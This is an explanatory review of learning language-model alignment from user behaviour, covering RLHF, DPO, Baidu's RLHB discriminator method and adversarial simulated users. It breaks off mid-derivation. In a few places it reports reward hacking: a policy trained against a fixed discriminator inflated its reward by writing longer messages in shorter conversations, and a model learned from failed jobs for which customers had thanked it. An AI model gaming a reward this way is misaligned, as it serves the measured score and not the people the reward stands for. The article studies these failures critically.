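# Learning language model alignment from what users do rather than from curated preference labels

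## What user behaviour can tell a model about preferences

A large language model responds to a prompt by generating one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token. Training on huge amounts of text makes a model fluent, but a fluent model may still answer a question badly or ignore it. Developers therefore add a stage called alignment, in which they adjust the model towards the responses people want. To find out what people want, they mostly pay annotators to read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. They can also learn from what users do. When a user copies an answer or asks the same question in other words, this gives some evidence of what they thought of the answer, without an annotator having to judge it.

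### How alignment from labels works

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI popularized in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Developers sample prompts, have a model write several answers to each, and ask annotators to compare the answers in pairs and choose the better one. Each choice, sometimes made by an AI judge instead of a person, is a curated preference label. In *The Real, the Better*, Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2024) at the Chinese search company Baidu used this procedure with experienced annotators and reported a labelling consistency of over 80%, so even professionals may disagree fairly often.

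The developers then fit a reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. For a pair with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, the training loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into a probability that the annotator picks the winner. Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a shirt, and the annotator prefers a list of clear steps to a vague paragraph. If the reward model scores the steps 1.2 and the paragraph 0.2, the difference is 1.0, the probability is $\sigma(1.0) \approx 0.73$ and the loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$. With the scores swapped, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Training lowers the loss by raising the winner's score relative to the loser's, and it pushes hardest where the model has the order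 wrong. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.2, because the loss depends only on the difference.

Last comes the training of the policy, which is the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution $\pi$ over responses to a prompt. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable:

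$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The subtracted term is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the policy as it stood before this stage. It averages the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become, over answers drawn from the policy itself. With $\beta = 0.1$, if the stain-removal steps are now 20 times as probable as they were under the reference model, the penalty on them is $0.1 \times \ln 20 \approx 0.3$, and their reward falls from 1.2 to 0.9. If an odd answer scores 1.4 but has become a thousand times as probable, its reward falls to 0.71. The penalty keeps the policy near text that the reward model can score meaningfully, and it limits reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward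 in ways that do not serve its purpose.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, drops the separate reward model. The best policy under the objective above has an exact formula: $\pi^*(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers share that term, so it cancels in the subtraction, and the reward model's loss becomes a loss on the policy:

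$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

At the start the policy equals the reference model, so the bracket is zero and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the policy then doubles the probability of the steps and halves that of the vague paragraph, the bracket becomes 0.14 (again with $\beta = 0.1$) and the loss falls to 0.63. To match the reward model's gap of 1.0, the odds between the two answers would have to shift by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. A small change per token is enough to produce this shift in a 200-token answer, since each token only has to become about 5% more probable.

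### Why developers look for another source

Labels cost money and time, and the annotators who make them usually don't need the answers they are judging, as the model's users do. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, add that labelling projects rely on developers' assumptions about what users expect, which the developers write into the annotators' guidelines. AI judges are cheaper, but Jiang and colleagues argue that their preferences, like those of annotators, usually differ from those of online users. Users' preferences also vary between people and change over time, while a label records one judgement made at one time. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint in *DRIFT*. All three groups propose an alternative to labels, so their claims about cost should be treated with some caution. The difference between annotators and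 users is harder to dismiss, because a larger budget buys more labels but doesn't put annotators in the users' position.

Most chatbots ask users for feedback directly, with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down under each answer, but few people seem to press them. Chang and colleagues put the share of users who do at 1–3%. They take the figure from *DRIFT*, where Wang and colleagues cite a May 2024 blog post by Tuomas Lounamaa on the website of Nebuly, a company that helps businesses analyse how people use their language-model products. The notice for a later Nebuly talk, AI Accelerator Institute's *How to build your own LLM user feedback loop with Nebuly* (2025), puts the share below 1%. As far as the citations show, the 1–3% figure comes from Nebuly, which sells a remedy for the shortage of feedback.

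Rates are better documented for compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put one prompt to two anonymous models. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports that visitors reacted to at least one message in 13% of conversations and cast a final vote in 36%. These are shares of conversations, so they do not contradict a figure about users. The site exists to collect preferences and, unlike ordinary chatbots, gives visitors an incentive to respond by naming the models only after they give feedback. Even so, more than half of the conversations ended with neither a reaction nor a vote.

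### Labels, reactions and behaviour

Researchers often call both annotators' comparisons and users' thumbs "explicit feedback", but the two differ in ways that matter for training. For curated preference labels, a developer chooses which answers to have judged, and every chosen answer gets a judgement. A volunteered reaction, such as a thumbs-up, a like or a heart, comes from someone with a real need, but only when that person feels moved to give it. Wang and colleagues warn in *DRIFT* that the users who do so tend to hold extreme opinions. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which a developer infers a preference, although the user was not giving feedback. Nearly every user produces some, but somebody has to interpret it.

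Volunteered reactions also need interpretation, as a cost-saving measure at compar:IA showed. When a prompt was repeated, the site sometimes chose at random between generating a fresh answer and reusing a stored one from the same model. Stored answers appeared almost at once, while fresh ones appeared gradually. Chen and colleagues found that stored answers received 62% fewer thumbs-up and 86% more thumbs-down than fresh ones from the same model to the same prompt. The texts were of nearly equal length, and most stored answers had been shown word for word to an earlier visitor as fresh ones, so users were reacting in large part to how the answers were delivered.

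With implicit feedback the ambiguity is worse, because the same act fits opposite states of mind:

| What the user does | If the answer was good | If it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks a link in it | The topic now interests them | They still need the answer and look for it elsewhere |
| Stays on it for a long time (dwell time) | They read it with care | They cannot find the point, or have left the desk |
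| Copies it | They put it into a document | They paste it into another chatbot to check it |
| Edits it | It needs only polish | It needs rewriting |
| Regenerates it | They want a further variant | They want a replacement |
| Rephrases the question | The answer showed them what to ask | The answer missed the question |
| Accepts a suggested text | It is what they meant to write | Correcting it is quicker than typing |
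| Abandons the session | They have what they came for | They have given up |
| Returns the next day | They trust the system | Yesterday's problem is still there |

For some of these rows, there is evidence of how much the signal reflects things other than preference. Chen and colleagues used congestion at the model providers, which delayed answers regardless of their content, and estimated that each doubling of the wait for the first exchange cut the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 22%. A developer who treated early departures as dissatisfaction with the text would therefore penalise the model for server delays. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, observe that people copy satisfying factual answers but rarely copy anything from open conversation, even when they like it, so the absence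 of copying doesn't prove dislike. The probability that a user shows any observable reaction to a response, called its propensity, thus varies with the kind of request.

Plain thanks can also mislead. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, trained a small model on those of its own attempts that seemed to have pleased simulated users. In one test, the customer could see the conversation but not the database the agent was supposed to change. There, 80% of the attempts selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. The classifier had read the reactions correctly, but the customers did not know that the job was undone, and even a skilled reading of behaviour cannot recover information the user never had.

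### From search and recommendation to chat

Search engines and recommender systems relied on signals from user behaviour long before chatbots existed, and Chang and colleagues describe clicks as perhaps the most important signal for training both. Thorsten Joachims's *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002) offered an influential way to interpret clicks, treating them as comparisons between results rather than as proof that a page was good. People scan a results page from the top, so someone who skips the second link and clicks the third has probably seen both and preferred the third. Each such pair has the same form as an annotator's preference label, and Joachims trained a ranking function on these pairs.

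In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008), Yifan Hu, Yehuda Koren and Chris Volinsky inferred preferences from television viewing records, which show what people watched but not what they disliked. They gave each household two values for every programme. The preference was 1 if the household had watched the programme at all and 0 otherwise, and the confidence in that preference grew with the amount of viewing. Not watching a programme therefore counted only as weak evidence against it, since the household might never have heard of it.

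Both solutions depend on conditions that chat mostly lacks. Joachims needed several options on the screen at once, and recommender systems need many people to see the same item. A chatbot usually shows one answer, just written for one person. Chang and colleagues note that links in chat answers attract few clicks, and that it is unclear what those clicks mean. Jiang and colleagues had the same problem at Baidu, where many search queries never recur, so the system gets only one chance to show an answer. The reward model's loss and DPO both require two answers to the same prompt and a judgement of which is better, whereas user behaviour typically provides one answer and a hint of what the user thought of it.

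In chat, users often comment on an answer in their next message. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives the example of a user who receives a plot and writes "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" The request implies that the plot fell short and specifies how to fix it, which is more information than a click provides. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) sorts such comments into five types: the user repeats or rephrases the request, points out an error and corrects it, points out an error without correcting it, asks for clarification, or expresses approval.

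The assumption behind learning from these messages can be written down. *UPSHIFT* (2026) does so with a quantity $R_u(y, x)$, the satisfaction of user $u$ with response $y$ to request $x$, which nobody can observe directly. If $x_0$ is the original request, and $Y_{t-1}$ and $Y_t$ are the model's responses before and after the follow-up message $x_t$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_u(Y_t, x_0) - R_u(Y_{t-1}, x_0) \mid x_t \text{ bears feedback}\big] > 0.$$

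The inequality means that, on average, people step in to get something better and succeed. It can fail in any single conversation, because the model may misunderstand the message or the user's goal may change. It also depends on the condition after the bar. A follow-up may move on to the next part of the task without complaining about the last one, so somebody must first separate the messages that contain feedback from those that do not.

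Genuine feedback from one user may still not apply to others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should be vegan. A model should not learn from that objection to give everyone vegan pasta. The researchers had a language model decide which complaints should apply to all users who ask the same question. It kept 47.9% of them, and a human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of its decisions. On that estimate, about half of the complaints reflect personal taste or circumstance, so they could help personalise a model but not train one for everybody.

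### On-policy data and online learning

Few open datasets of user conversations exist. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) attributes this to the lack of an effective method for learning from them. Much of the public research therefore uses WildChat, which contains several million conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT in exchange for agreeing to have their chats collected anonymously. Researchers who train other models on WildChat are therefore using people's reactions to OpenAI's models.

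Such data are off-policy because a different model, or an older version of the same one, produced the responses. On-policy data consist of responses by the current version of the model in training. A model learns most directly from its own responses. Lowering the probability of a mistake it would never make changes its behaviour little, and the logs may not contain the mistakes it does make. Ordinary RLHF avoids this problem by using a reward model to score each new answer without a person rating it. A user's reaction, however, applies only to the answer that the user saw. Once training has changed the model, developers must either show its new answers to people or use a reward model to predict how they would have reacted.

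As a compromise, *DRIFT*, by Wang and colleagues, combines off-policy negative examples with on-policy positive ones. The rejected answer in each DPO pair is a logged one that dissatisfied a real user, and the preferred answer is sampled anew from the current model in every round. No user has confirmed that the new answer is better, so the method relies on the model to improve on the logged one.

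Online learning repeatedly updates the model with data collected while it is in use. In Kongsilp's experiments, a small model attempts 30 new tasks each day, and a simulated user responds to each attempt in words. A judge, which in some runs is a separate model that reads those responses, selects the attempts worth learning from. At night the system trains a small set of added weights on the selected attempts and recent earlier ones, 150 training examples in all, and the updated model is used the next day. The data stay close to on-policy and reflect what users currently ask for. But each day's attempts also come from a model shaped by earlier selections, so if the judge accepts a failed attempt, similar failures become more likely the next day, and the judge may accept them again.

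## Baidu's discriminator trained on search users' behaviour

Baidu's search engine can show a language model's answer at the top of the results page. In *The Real, the Better*, Jiang and colleagues used this feature to gather training data. They showed model answers to randomly chosen queries, anonymously recorded what users did with them, and kept about 100,000 triples of query, answer and behaviour. Since many queries never recur, they tried two methods that need only one answer per query. The simpler one trains a classifier to predict users' behaviour and rewards the policy for answers with good predictions. The other, Reinforcement Learning with Human Behaviors (RLHB), trains a second language model, the discriminator, to distinguish logged triples from triples containing the policy's own answers. It rewards the policy when the discriminator classifies the policy's triples as logged.

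### Four counts and a reward

The researchers used four counts: page views (how often people searched for the query and saw the answer), clicks on the answer, likes and dislikes. Users volunteer likes and dislikes, while views and clicks are implicit feedback. All four are totals over everyone who saw the answer, so they describe an average searcher and don't show how people differ.

Most answers get at most one view or click, and a few get enormous numbers. To keep those few from swamping the rest, Jiang and colleagues replace each count $x$ with $\log(1+x)$ and divide the resulting range into $N$ equal intervals. Suppose the highest count is 9,999 and $N$ is 4. Counts from 0 to 8 then form level 1, counts from 9 to 98 level 2, counts from 99 to 998 level 3, and anything higher level 4. A rise from 10 likes to 100 weighs as much as a rise from 100 to 1,000. For reinforcement learning, they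 combine the four signals into one number:

$$r = \frac{\text{likes} - \text{dislikes}}{\text{page views} + \text{clicks}}.$$

An answer with 20 likes, 2 dislikes, 500 views and 50 clicks has levels of 2, 1, 3 and 2, so its reward is $(2-1)/(3+2) = 0.2$. If the clicks rise to 200 and nothing else changes, the click level becomes 3 and the reward falls to 0.17. This is odd, because the researchers list clicks among the positive signals, together with views and likes, yet in their formula more clicks can only move the reward closer to zero, whether the answer is liked or disliked. Dividing by views makes sense, since 20 likes in 500 views mean more than 20 likes in 50,000, but dividing by clicks makes sense only if a click is another chance to react rather than a sign of approval. Clicks also suffer from selection bias, as Wang and colleagues point out for implicit feedback in general.

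### Predicting behaviour with a classifier

The simpler method has the name RLHBC, with the last letter standing for "classifier". The classifier reads a query and an answer and predicts a level for each of the four counts. Its training loss is the cross-entropy

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j} b_{ij}\log \hat b_{ij},$$

where $M$ is the number of examples, $b_{ij}$ is 1 for the level that occurred and 0 for the others, and $\hat b_{ij}$ is the predicted probability. If the classifier gave the correct level a probability of 0.6, the loss is $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$; at 0.1 it would be 2.30. After training, the classifier takes the reward model's place in ordinary RLHF, and the formula above turns its predictions into a reward. *From Prompting to Alignment* (2025) follows the same pattern for a system that suggests further queries, with a reward equal to the predicted probability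 that the user clicks at least one suggestion.

Unlike a reward model trained on pairs of answers, the classifier scores each answer alone, so the influence of the query doesn't cancel out. A query about a celebrity may draw thousands of views whatever the answer looks like, so the classifier can reduce its loss by recognising popular topics. If answers to popular queries tend to share a style, it may also learn to score that style highly.

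### Adversarial training

RLHB replaces the prediction of behaviour with a comparison between real and generated data. The idea comes from Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, who trained two networks against each other. A generator produces data, for example images. A discriminator receives both real and generated examples and outputs the probability $D$ that an example is real. They compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, each side forcing the other to improve. The discriminator maximises

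$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{real}}}\big[\log D(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{model}}}\big[\log(1-D(y))\big],$$

which grows when real examples get high scores and generated ones low scores. The generator learns to raise the scores of its own examples.

One can work out the best possible discriminator for one example at a time. An example $y$ contributes $p_{\text{real}}\log D + p_{\text{model}}\log(1-D)$ to the objective. Setting the derivative with respect to $D$ to zero gives

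$$\frac{p_{\text{real}}}{D} - \frac{p_{\text{model}}}{1-D} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad D^*(y) = \frac{p_{\text{real}}(y)}{p_{\text{real}}(y)+p_{\text{model}}(y)}.$$

If an answer has probability 0.3 in the real data and 0.1 under the model, the ideal score is $0.3/0.4 = 0.75$. At that score the answer contributes about −0.225 to the objective, compared with −0.277 at a score of 0.5 and −0.262 at 0.9. If the model's probability rises to 0.3, the ideal score falls to 0.5, and at 0.6 it falls to 0.33. A high score therefore means that the model produces an answer too rarely, and the score falls as the model produces it more often. A reward model, by contrast, gives an answer the same score however often the policy produces it.

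Goodfellow and colleagues substituted the ideal discriminator into the objective and obtained $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are equal. The generator therefore does best against an ideal discriminator by reproducing the real distribution exactly, at which point every score is 0.5. But a discriminator too weak to find any difference also returns 0.5 for everything, so a score of 0.5 proves a good match only if the discriminator is good.

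Jiang and colleagues print the term for generated examples as $1-\log D$ instead of $\log(1-D)$. Taken literally, this would change the method, because each answer would contribute $(p_{\text{real}}-p_{\text{model}})\log D$ plus a constant, and that expression has no maximum between 0 and 1. The best score would be 1 for any answer more frequent in the logs than under the model, even with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.29, and as close to 0 as possible for any answer less frequent. In their experiments, however, the scores settle at around 0.4 to 0.5, so they probably trained with the standard objective and misplaced a bracket in the paper.

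In adversarial training, an image generator can learn from the discriminator's gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the score. Text consists of separate tokens that cannot change gradually, so the score has to serve as a reward for reinforcement learning. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) developed this approach for control tasks, such as making simulated bodies walk, in which the agent had recordings of an expert but no measure of success. The obvious solution, behavioural cloning, trains the agent to copy the expert's action in each recorded situation, but small errors accumulate and carry the agent into situations that the recordings do not cover. Ho and Ermon trained a discriminator to tell the agent's actions from the expert's and rewarded the agent for actions that resembled the expert's. On a simulated humanoid, their agent matched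 the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance.

### Asking for good behaviour in words

Because imitation requires good examples, Jiang and colleagues could have used only answers with strong positive feedback, but these are rare and concentrated on a few popular queries. They therefore keep the whole log and give both models the users' behaviour as an input. They credit this idea to the Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen and colleagues published in 2021. That system learns from both good and bad attempts, with each attempt's outcome as part of the input. After training, the operator specifies a good outcome to get a good attempt.

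In RLHB, the policy receives a query and a plain-language description of the desired user behaviour, for instance that the answer should get many likes and few dislikes, and writes an answer. The discriminator, also a language model, reads the query, answer and behaviour, and outputs the probability that this triple comes from the real log. The reward is that probability minus the usual KL penalty. The discriminator keeps training alongside the policy, with logged triples as real examples and the policy's triples as fake ones. After training, the operator no longer needs the discriminator and puts the most favourable behaviour into every prompt.

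The researchers update the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm in RLHF. A third network, the critic, predicts the reward to expect for a given query and behaviour. If the critic expects 0.45 and the discriminator returns 0.60, the answer did better than expected and PPO makes it more probable. The size of the surprise is called the advantage, $A$. To prevent a single lucky score from changing the policy too much, PPO maximises

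$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\ell A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\ell,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\Big], \qquad \ell = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x,b)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x,b)},$$

where $x$ is the query, $b$ the behaviour, and the clip function keeps $\ell$ between the two limits. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a positive advantage, the policy gains nothing more from the update once the new probability is 1.2 times the old one.

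### Looking real and being preferred

The word "real" invites a misunderstanding here. The logged answers are real in the sense that Baidu showed them to people, but a language model wrote them too. Without the behaviour in the prompt, a perfectly trained policy would reproduce the output of the model that filled the log, with good and bad answers in the old proportions. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) makes the general point that the reward in adversarial imitation need not correspond to any true reward, although it does lead the agent to match its examples. Any improvement in RLHB has to come from the condition. Bayes' rule shows how:

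$$p_{\text{real}}(y\mid x,b) = p_{\text{real}}(y\mid x)\cdot\frac{p(b\mid x,y)}{p(b\mid x)}.$$

Given a behaviour, the probability of an answer is its old probability multiplied by the ratio of how often the behaviour follows that answer to how often it follows answers to the query in general. Suppose half the logged answers to questions about stains are clear steps and half are vague paragraphs. The steps get many likes 8% of the time and the paragraphs 2%, so the overall rate is 5%. Steps then make up $0.5 \times 0.08/0.05 = 0.8$ of the answers with many likes. A policy that matches the log perfectly will write steps 80% of the time when asked for an answer with many likes, up from 50%.

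The gain is real but limited. The policy still writes a vague paragraph one time in five because some vague paragraphs were popular. RLHF has no such target and would keep favouring the steps until the KL penalty stopped it. The factor also equals 1 whenever behaviour does not depend on the answer. Page views depend mainly on how many people search for something, so asking for many views should do little to improve an answer.

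The training also doesn't guarantee that the discriminator makes much use of the behaviour. If the policy's answers differ from the logged ones in style, the discriminator can separate them by style and ignore the rest of the triple. The policy is then rewarded for imitating the log's style, whether or not people liked it. Another problem is that, when the policy is in use, every prompt specifies the most favourable behaviour. Obscure queries with thousands of likes hardly ever occur in the log, so the policy has to extrapolate from popular queries.

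Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, found that discriminators were better at recognising where an answer came from than at recognising a good one. They trained simple discriminators to separate demonstrations by GPT-5.1, written for adults or for children, from answers by the smaller model GPT-OSS-20B. Given one answer from each source, the discriminators scored the demonstration higher 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. They were then used to choose the best of 16 answers by the smaller model. An AI judge preferred the chosen answer to a random alternative in only 54% of decided comparisons for adults and 63% for children. The researchers suspect that the 16 answers were too similar to leave much choice, but note that ranking answers from a single source is a different task from telling two sources apart. Their method worked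 better as a training reward. It raised a small model's win rate against its original version to 85.8%, from 79.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations. A stronger model had written those demonstrations, so resembling them was an improvement in itself, whereas there is no assurance that resembling the data in Baidu's log would be.

### What the evaluations found

Jiang and colleagues started from an internal 13-billion-parameter model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or training on example answers. They applied RLHF, RLHBC and RLHB to it separately, using annotators' preference labels for RLHF. They also applied each of the two behaviour methods to the RLHF-trained model. GPT-4 Turbo then compared pairs of answers, seeing each pair in both orders. Human raters graded each answer on a four-level scale for quality and a three-level scale for satisfaction, which also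 took format and length into account.

| Comparison | GPT-4 Turbo | Raters: quality | Raters: satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF against SFT | Clear gain, 71% wins | No significant difference | About equal |
| RLHBC against SFT | No significant difference | Gain close to significance | Worse |
| RLHB against SFT | No significant difference | Significant gain | RLHB similar to RLHF |
| RLHF+RLHBC against RLHF | No significant difference | 22% wins, 15% losses; close to significance | Worse |
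| RLHF+RLHB against RLHF | No significant difference | 19% wins, 6% losses; significant | Better by 9% |

GPT-4's ratings showed a large gain from RLHF and none from RLHB, while the human raters found a gain from RLHB and, in direct comparisons, no significant gain from RLHF. Jiang and colleagues suggest that gaps in GPT-4's knowledge make its ratings unreliable. This is possible, but they ran no experiment to test whether the disagreement came from such gaps or from different preferences.

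RLHB and RLHF had about the same share of answers graded good or excellent, and every trained model beat SFT on this measure, by margins between 6% and 18%. RLHB also matched RLHF on satisfaction, but RLHF did no better than SFT there, so the match doesn't show that RLHB improved on SFT. The gain from adding RLHB to RLHF is better evidence for RLHB. The combined model was the only one to reach 60% good or excellent answers. The raters saw no difference in about three quarters of the comparisons, but they preferred the combined model three to one in the rest. In a sample of 100 pairs, that would be 19 wins and 6 losses, and a difference this large would occur by chance only about 1.5% of the time. However, the combined model also had an extra round of training, and the experiment didn't include a version trained for equally long on uninformative behaviour, so some of the gain may have other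 causes.

The choice of judges is also strange. The researchers argue for learning from behaviour because annotators and AI judges have different preferences from online users, yet they evaluated the result with experienced annotators and an AI judge. They report no like rates, click rates or other reactions from searchers who saw the new answers. A live comparison on a small share of Baidu's traffic would have been the obvious test of a method meant to please searchers.

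### Why a fixed discriminator failed

The training curves show how much harder the adversarial reward is to optimise. Under RLHF, the policy's win rate as judged by the reward model rose to nearly 0.95. Under RLHBC, it fluctuated around 0.4. Under RLHB, the discriminator's scores for generated answers started near 0.5, fell sharply as the discriminator improved, and settled at around 0.4 to 0.5. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy had learned to confuse the discriminator. The expected returns kept fluctuating because the critic had to predict rewards from a discriminator that was itself changing. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) describes the same instability in a system that accompanies musicians. Later designs include measures to limit it. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), for example, updates the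 discriminator only when its accuracy drops below a threshold. At Baidu, sampling four or six answers at a time instead of one made training considerably steadier, while halving the batch size made little difference.

To prevent overfitting, the researchers also deliberately label a proportion $\kappa$ of highly rewarded real triples as fake when training the discriminator. When they raised $\kappa$ to 50%, the discriminator collapsed and gave generated answers scores of almost 1.0. The objective alone does not explain this, because if the mislabelled triples resemble the real ones overall, the ideal score cannot exceed $1/(1+0.5) \approx 0.67$. The network must therefore have failed to learn. When every answer scores near 1.0, the policy also gets no training signal favouring one answer over another.

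In another experiment they trained a discriminator beforehand and froze it, to see whether it could serve as an ordinary reward model. It kept scoring generated answers at about 0.6 even as the policy changed. They conclude that the discriminator needs the adversarial process. More generally, a frozen discriminator's scores become outdated as the policy changes. In the earlier example of an answer with a real probability of 0.3, a discriminator frozen at the start would still return 0.75 after the policy had come to produce that answer 90% of the time, whereas an updated one would return 0.25. Wiliński and colleagues refit theirs during training for this reason, and *GLARE* (2026) updates its discriminator with negative examples from the latest policy. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), a policy trained against a fixed discriminator maximised its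 reward within 75 steps by writing longer messages in shorter conversations.

Baidu's frozen discriminator failed differently. Its scores barely moved, rather than climbing as the policy exploited it. It had also learned a different task from the discriminator in RLHB. Its fake examples were logged answers paired with someone else's feedback, so it was never trained on the policy's answers as fakes. By the derivation above, its ideal score is $p(b\mid x,y)/\big(p(b\mid x,y)+p(b)\big)$, where $p(b)$ is the overall frequency of the behaviour. In the stain example, with a request for many likes and an overall frequency of 5%, the clear steps would score $0.08/0.13 \approx 0.62$ and the vague paragraph $0.02/0.07 \approx 0.29$. Such a discriminator should make a useful reward model, arguably a more direct one than the adversarial version, since it measures how well an answer fits the behaviour.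 The flat scores may mean that Baidu's discriminator had learned little about how searchers' behaviour depends on the text of an answer. That would be a problem for RLHB too, which relies on the same relationship.

To help isolate the effect of users' behaviour, the researchers could have trained RLHB with randomly shuffled behaviours, or conditioned the finished policy on many dislikes and checked whether its answers got worse. They report neither test, so their gains show that the whole procedure helped somewhat, but not how much of the improvement came from users' behaviour.

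### The claim of continual learning

Jiang and colleagues present adaptation as RLHB's main advantage over RLHF. In RLHF, using new preference data requires training a new reward model and then running another round of reinforcement learning. In RLHB, the discriminator and the policy train together and behaviour enters as text, so the researchers expect to realign the policy as soon as new feedback arrives. They also expect the method to extend to multi-turn conversations. They tested neither expectation, because they used one batch of logged triples, each with a single query and answer, and never deployed the trained policy to collect reactions to its own answers.

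Repeated rounds of training would overcome the limit that imitation sets on a single round. In the stain example, the policy writes clear steps 80% of the time after one round. If Baidu then deployed it, logged the reactions and trained again, the share of answers with many likes that give clear steps would rise to 94%, and after a third round to 98%. Repetition would amplify errors in the same way. If people liked confident answers regardless of accuracy, each round would make the answers more confident. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes a similar procedure without a discriminator. A model learns to write responses that match a given comment, then is asked for responses that would earn positive comments, receives new comments on them and trains again.

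Jiang and colleagues posted their paper as a preprint on 1 May 2024 and have not revised it since. No independent replication seems to have appeared, and one would be hard to carry out without Baidu's internal model and search logs. The closest successor is also from Baidu and shares two researchers, Lingyong Yan and Dawei Yin, with the original paper. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a search system built from four cooperating language-model agents and presents RLHB as the way to train the agent that writes the answers. It repeats the equations, including $1-\log D$, but adds no new results for RLHB. In a test of the complete system on 1% of Baidu's search traffic, people changed their queries 1.45% less often than with the old search engine, and the number of daily users was 1.85% higher. These figures can't be credited to RLHB because the new system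 also plans searches and calls external tools.

Other search companies use behaviour more directly as a reward. *UniSearch* (2025), a video search system, adds clicks, likes and downloads to its reward without training a discriminator. *OneSearch-V2* (2026), a shopping search system, replaces its earlier reward model with direct rewards for items that users click or buy, giving purchases more weight than clicks. It can be updated continuously as new queries come in. Unlike Baidu's answer writer, both systems recommend existing videos or products that many people can react to, so a reaction to an item remains useful the next time that item is a candidate.

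## Discriminators that separate human from model-written dialogue

Language models wrote both the real and the fake answers that Baidu's discriminator compared. Conversation logs also contain messages written by users, from which a discriminator can learn how humans behave in a chat. The obvious model to train against such a discriminator is a simulated user, a language model that plays the user's part so that developers can test a chatbot without exposing anyone to its mistakes. By 2018, dialogue researchers were using discriminators to filter out unrealistic simulated experience, and in 2019 a recommender-systems group trained an adversarial model of users' choices and used it to train a recommendation policy.

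### Training a simulated user

*Adversarial Training for Failure-Sensitive User Simulation in Mental Health Dialogue Optimization* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated user built for Ash, a mental health support chatbot. Six of the seven researchers work for Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash. Their method, DIAL, begins with supervised fine-tuning on up to 160,000 anonymised sessions from users who had agreed to share them. A 70-billion-parameter model learns to predict the user's next message from the conversation so far and a description of the user. The description includes a profile, summaries of earlier sessions and a summary of the session the model is about to simulate.

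Fine-tuning on more sessions eventually made the simulated users more repetitive. In a real session, 86% of word pairs are distinct on average. The simulator's sessions reached 78% after training on 40,000 sessions but fell to 73% after 160,000, because it had learned the common phrasings at the expense of the rare ones. The adversarial stage is meant to restore the variety.

For this stage, a smaller language model serves as the discriminator. It reads a session and, after every user message, estimates the probability $p_t$ that the session is real. It takes all earlier messages into account, since anybody might write "I don't know" once, but a user who writes it in every second message looks suspicious. Each message then earns a reward equal to the change it caused in the log-odds:

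$$r_t = \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} - \log\frac{p_{t-1}}{1-p_{t-1}}.$$

If a message lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.3, its reward is $-0.85 - 0.41 \approx -1.25$. A rise from 0.50 to 0.55 gives a reward of 0.20, while one from 0.90 to 0.95 gives 0.75, because the probability is harder to raise when it is already close to 1.

The reward has a simple meaning if the discriminator is ideal. The odds $p_t/(1-p_t)$ then equal the frequency of the session so far among real sessions, divided by its frequency among simulated ones. Subtracting the previous log-odds leaves only the contribution of the latest message $u_t$, provided that the chatbot's replies are distributed alike in both kinds of session:

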